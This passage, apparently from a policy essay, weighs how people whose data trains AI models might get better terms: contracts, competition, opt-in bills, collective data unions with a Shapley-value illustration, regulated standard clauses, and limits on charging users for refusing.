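Licensing is also a small part of Reddit's business. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that Reddit earned $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, only $48 million of it from sources other than advertising. That $48 million includes premium subscriptions as well as data licences, according to PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with $585m revenue in Q3*.

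If all of it came from licences and Reddit shared it equally among its 130.3 million daily users, each would get 37 cents for the quarter, or about $1.50 a year. If Reddit instead paid only the 1% who wrote the most useful posts, each would get nearly $150 a year. That might matter to a volunteer who spends evenings answering plumbing questions, but Reddit would have to decide whose answers were most useful.

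In return for their posts, Reddit users get a free forum, other people's answers and a promise that paying licensees will delete posts that users delete. But they had the forum before Reddit sold any training data, and none of these benefits increases when Reddit signs another licence.

### The case for contracts

Contracts let organizations ask for terms that fit their different needs, an advantage the critics leave out. A bank may need control of its encryption keys, a school may need its pupils' chats deleted every month, and a game studio may mainly want its scripts kept secret. A statute usually has to set one rule for all of them.

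Contracts also change faster than laws. Anthropic revised its retention rule within about three months of customers' complaints, while the EU has been debating its changes to the GDPR for more than a year. AI products change every few months, so a rule that is slow to change can prohibit something harmless or fail to cover something dangerous.

Contracts also apply across borders. A clinic in a country with no privacy statute can get the same promise from OpenAI as a clinic in Germany, and that promise may be the only protection the first clinic's patients have.

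The best economic argument for letting contracts set the rules is that people value confidentiality differently. A hobbyist who asks a chatbot for recipes may not care whether the developer trains on the conversations, and would rather have the service free. An insurer cares a great deal and can pay for confidentiality. A choice of terms can leave both better off. If legislators gave everyone the insurer's terms, developers might charge the hobbyist or offer a worse free product.

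These are good arguments for letting businesses negotiate with each other. They are weaker for consumers, who get the same default whether or not they pay. Developers also let free users opt out without losing the service, so their business evidently doesn't depend on any one person's data, though it might depend on most people not opting out. The arguments are weakest for people who appear in others' chats, because developers don't sell them confidentiality.

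### Whether competition improves the terms

Edwards and colleagues suggested that future research examine whether competition produces fairer terms or "a de facto cartel" goes on imposing the clauses that most favour a few powerful companies. They thought the cartel "sadly more likely".

Competition has improved terms for large businesses. The clearest example is the dispute over Anthropic's retention rule, when OpenAI offered an alternative and Anthropic soon did the same.

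Smaller customers have won changes when they were organised and angry. In 2024 Findaway Voices, an audiobook distributor owned by Spotify, claimed an irrevocable licence over authors' work. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the New Age of the TOS Rights Grab* reports that it removed much of the strongest language after a backlash. A year earlier it had halted an arrangement that gave recordings to Apple for machine learning. Unlike most chatbot users, authors depend on their rights for a living and talk to each other.

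Consumer terms have mostly moved the other way. In *Opt-out or consent*, Olivato (2024) noted that large technology companies tended to obtain training data through opt-outs rather than consent. Anthropic and GitHub have since adopted that approach. In *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Naidu (2026) found that large companies stepped up their data collection for AI during 2025, although their policies varied between jurisdictions.

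The companies have converged on the same default, but there is no evidence that they agreed to it, as a cartel would. A company that switched to opt-in would immediately lose most of its training conversations and gain only the customers who noticed the change and cared enough to move. Each company can reach the same default by making that calculation separately. Naidu's finding suggests that consumer terms may vary more because of differences in law than because of competition.

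### Requiring an opt-in

Several American legislators want to change the default by law. In March 2024, Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján proposed the AI CONSENT Act, which would have required online platforms to get informed consent before training AI on personal data. Axios' *Senators unveil AI data consent bill* (2024) reported that the FTC would enforce the bill, taking "consumer fatigue" into account. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

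The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue any company that used their data without their clear, affirmative consent. A successful claimant would get at least $1,000, and possibly three times the company's profits from the data. Companies could not force these claims into arbitration or prevent people from suing as a group.

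The bill covers any information that relates to a specific individual, so a developer would need consent from the person a chat is about as well as from the person who typed it. This would fill the largest gap in the contracts. But a developer has no practical way to ask everyone named on the public web, and if it trained on data about ten million people without their consent, it would owe at least $10 billion. The bill could therefore stop developers from using much of the web, even for harmless purposes. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

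SB 3180, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, is narrower. As drafted, it would require companies from January 2027 to get written consent before training on a user's information and keeping it indefinitely, unless they met an alternative requirement about their default settings.

Part of this is already law for children under 13. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) reports the FTC's position that disclosing a child's information to another company to train AI is not integral to a service, and so needs separate parental consent. Companies had until April 2026 to comply (Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*). The requirement covers sharing with others, so it does not settle whether a company may train its own model on children's chats.

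Supporters of an opt-in seldom mention that it could favor established developers. Unless the law also covered old data, these developers would keep the conversations they had already collected, while new entrants would need permission for every one.

### Bargaining together

Individuals might get better terms if they negotiated as a group. Jia and colleagues list several ways to do this. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence propose data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes. Data unions would bargain for their members, as trade unions do. Cooperatives let members pool their data, as MIDATA already does with health data.

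Jia and colleagues propose a market in which temporary unions form around particular tasks. A developer would run small experiments to estimate how much each dataset improved a model and pay accordingly. The union could divide the money by Shapley value, which is the average of what a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors might join.

Suppose nurses' notes alone improve a model by 4 points, pharmacists' notes alone by 2, and both together by 10. The nurses add 4 points if they join first and 8 if they join second, so their share is the average, 6. The pharmacists add 2 or 6, so their share is 4. The shares add up to 10, and both groups are rewarded for the extra improvement that comes from combining their notes.

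The researchers have not built or tested this market, and they acknowledge that prices could collapse for data that many people can supply, such as most ordinary conversations. If a union of chatbot users asked for $20 each, a developer could train on the chats of people who hadn't joined. Members would need to offer something scarce, as nurses and songwriters do. In 2025 the Swedish music society STIM began offering AI companies a collective licence that pays royalties to songwriters, which it could do because it already managed its members' rights.

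Success for some groups would harm others. The essay *Almost everybody including both data* warns that stricter data rules would probably put more knowledge behind paywalls, and that one group's openly shared data can weaken another group's bargaining power.

### Standard clauses and outside review

Legislators could instead regulate what the contracts contain. The GSA's draft clause would do this for one very large buyer. Edwards and colleagues point to China, where companies must submit their terms to the internet regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public. They suggest regulators could use such approval to standardise terms and remove abusive ones. Requiring approval would also slow new products and give officials a great deal of power over what people can use.

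The same researchers regret that the EU dropped a clause from its AI Act that would have restricted unfair terms imposed on small firms by suppliers of general-purpose AI. Since September 2025, another EU law, the Data Act, has provided some of that protection by making certain unfair terms about data unenforceable when one business imposes them on another. A term is presumed unfair if it lets the stronger party use the weaker party's commercially sensitive data in a way that significantly harms the weaker party's legitimate interests. A small European firm could try this argument against a supplier that insisted on training on the firm's documents.

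Woods is sceptical of sweeping legislation and would rather have courts review the terms. He proposes that state attorneys general sue to block clauses that conflict with public policy, since no individual user has enough at stake to sue. He calls this an "ugly, second-best solution" because it lets unelected judges second-guess private agreements.

### Banning a charge for refusal

People gain little from a right to refuse if they can't bear the consequences of refusing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would invalidate consent that a company required for access to its service, if the use of data went beyond what the service needed. In 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for a similar practice in advertising, in which users had to either pay for Facebook and Instagram or let Meta combine their data for personalised advertisements.

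A complete ban on charging customers to keep their data out of AI training might lead suppliers to raise everyone's prices or withdraw their cheapest plans. It would also be hard to enforce against a company like Atlassian, which sells the right to refuse as one feature of a larger package and could say that customers were paying for the other features.

Under California's privacy statute, a business may charge a different price to people who use the rights the statute grants, but only if the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data to the business. Legislators could extend that rule to AI training. If a platform earned $1.50 a year from a user's posts, it could not then justify charging $60 to leave them out.
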